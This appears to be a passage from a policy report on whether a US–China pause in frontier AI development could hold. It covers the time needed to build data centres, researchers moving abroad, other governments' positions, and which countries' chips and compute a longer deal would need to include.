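Building new data centres also takes too long to help another state exploit a short pause. A large AI data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Even in the Emirates, a site approved on the first day of a one-year American pause would open after the pause ended. However, companies could redirect chips to sites already under construction. A slowdown lasting three or four years would also leave time to build many new sites.

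If the United States capped compute only within its borders, American companies could put the chips above the cap in Malaysia, because the November 2026 licensing rule for Southeast Asia exempts them. The United States would need to change its rules to prevent this.

### Whether researchers would leave

The US government could not hold on to researchers as easily as chips. Redwood Research expects that individuals could leave with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with a laboratory that still had its code, weights and compute. These researchers would be more valuable to a country that already had a serious AI project. During a long pause, that country might well be China, which would gain both their knowledge and their labour.

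Past migration is a poor guide to how many AI researchers would leave the United States during a slowdown. Researchers have mostly moved there for its salaries and chips, and no American government has yet told them to stop training stronger models. Some would probably stay to work on safety or products, especially if they thought the pause would be short. Support for the July letter on pacing AI research suggests that others might welcome a pause.

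### What other governments have said about limits

Few governments have asked for a slowdown, although many have little to lose from one. Leicht told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that countries without their own frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI and get few of its benefits. Their governments have mostly responded by asking for more AI. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

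All 193 UN members could take part in the dialogue. There, the European Union warned against a "race to the bottom", which is a call for common standards more than for slower development. The EU had just postponed its own rules for high-risk AI by 16 months. The UN's scientific panel warned that clear evidence of danger might come too late to act on, but it deliberately recommended no policies. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

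Both superpowers have also gathered countries around their own programmes. At a Pax Silica summit in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement that Tanner and colleagues describe as supporting a "pro-growth approach" to AI. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Ten partners joined it that month, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union.

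Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16 to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan are among the Asian members. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier, so countries don't necessarily see the two as rival camps.

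Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the new organisation's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and to promote its "healthy and orderly development". That could in principle include limits, but neither the published aims nor the Chinese foreign ministry's account of them mentions a slowdown. The ministry says members will coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards. The organisation could help Beijing present a future agreement with Washington to developing countries, many of which want access to AI more than restraint.

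### Whether a US–China deal would need them

The United States and China could begin a pause of a year or so without any other country's agreement. They have between 82% and 90% of the world's AI compute, depending on the count, and nobody else could build a leading laboratory in that time. American export rules would have to stay in force so that companies could not move their chips to other countries.

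Some countries would have to help sooner if the deal relied on counting chips. The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so Beijing would object to Taiwan signing as a separate party. Negotiators might avoid this problem by using sales records from Nvidia and other American chip designers. They would also want the Netherlands and Japan to keep limiting sales of chipmaking machines, although China would probably ask for those limits to end.

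A longer deal would need more members, because other countries can already carry out a single large training run. The European Union plans up to five "Gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. If the chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their top speed, one Gigafactory could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the Claude models of 2026 needed, in 29 days. Leicht expects none to operate before 2028. Europe would then have enough chips to train a frontier model, but it would still need the experience and the experiments that go into one.

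The Gulf states would matter by about the same time. Humain, a Saudi company, aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, enough to power almost 1.5 million H100s. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) doubts that Humain will find enough Western customers. If American companies needed even less of this capacity during a slowdown, Chinese companies would be obvious replacements, and American licensing rules would be the only obstacle.

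A country outside the deal could damage it without coming close to the frontier. France was far behind both superpowers when it tested nuclear weapons during the moratorium of 1958–61, but its tests gave the Soviet Union something to complain about. A French or Emirati training run during a pause could give the United States or China a similar excuse to leave.
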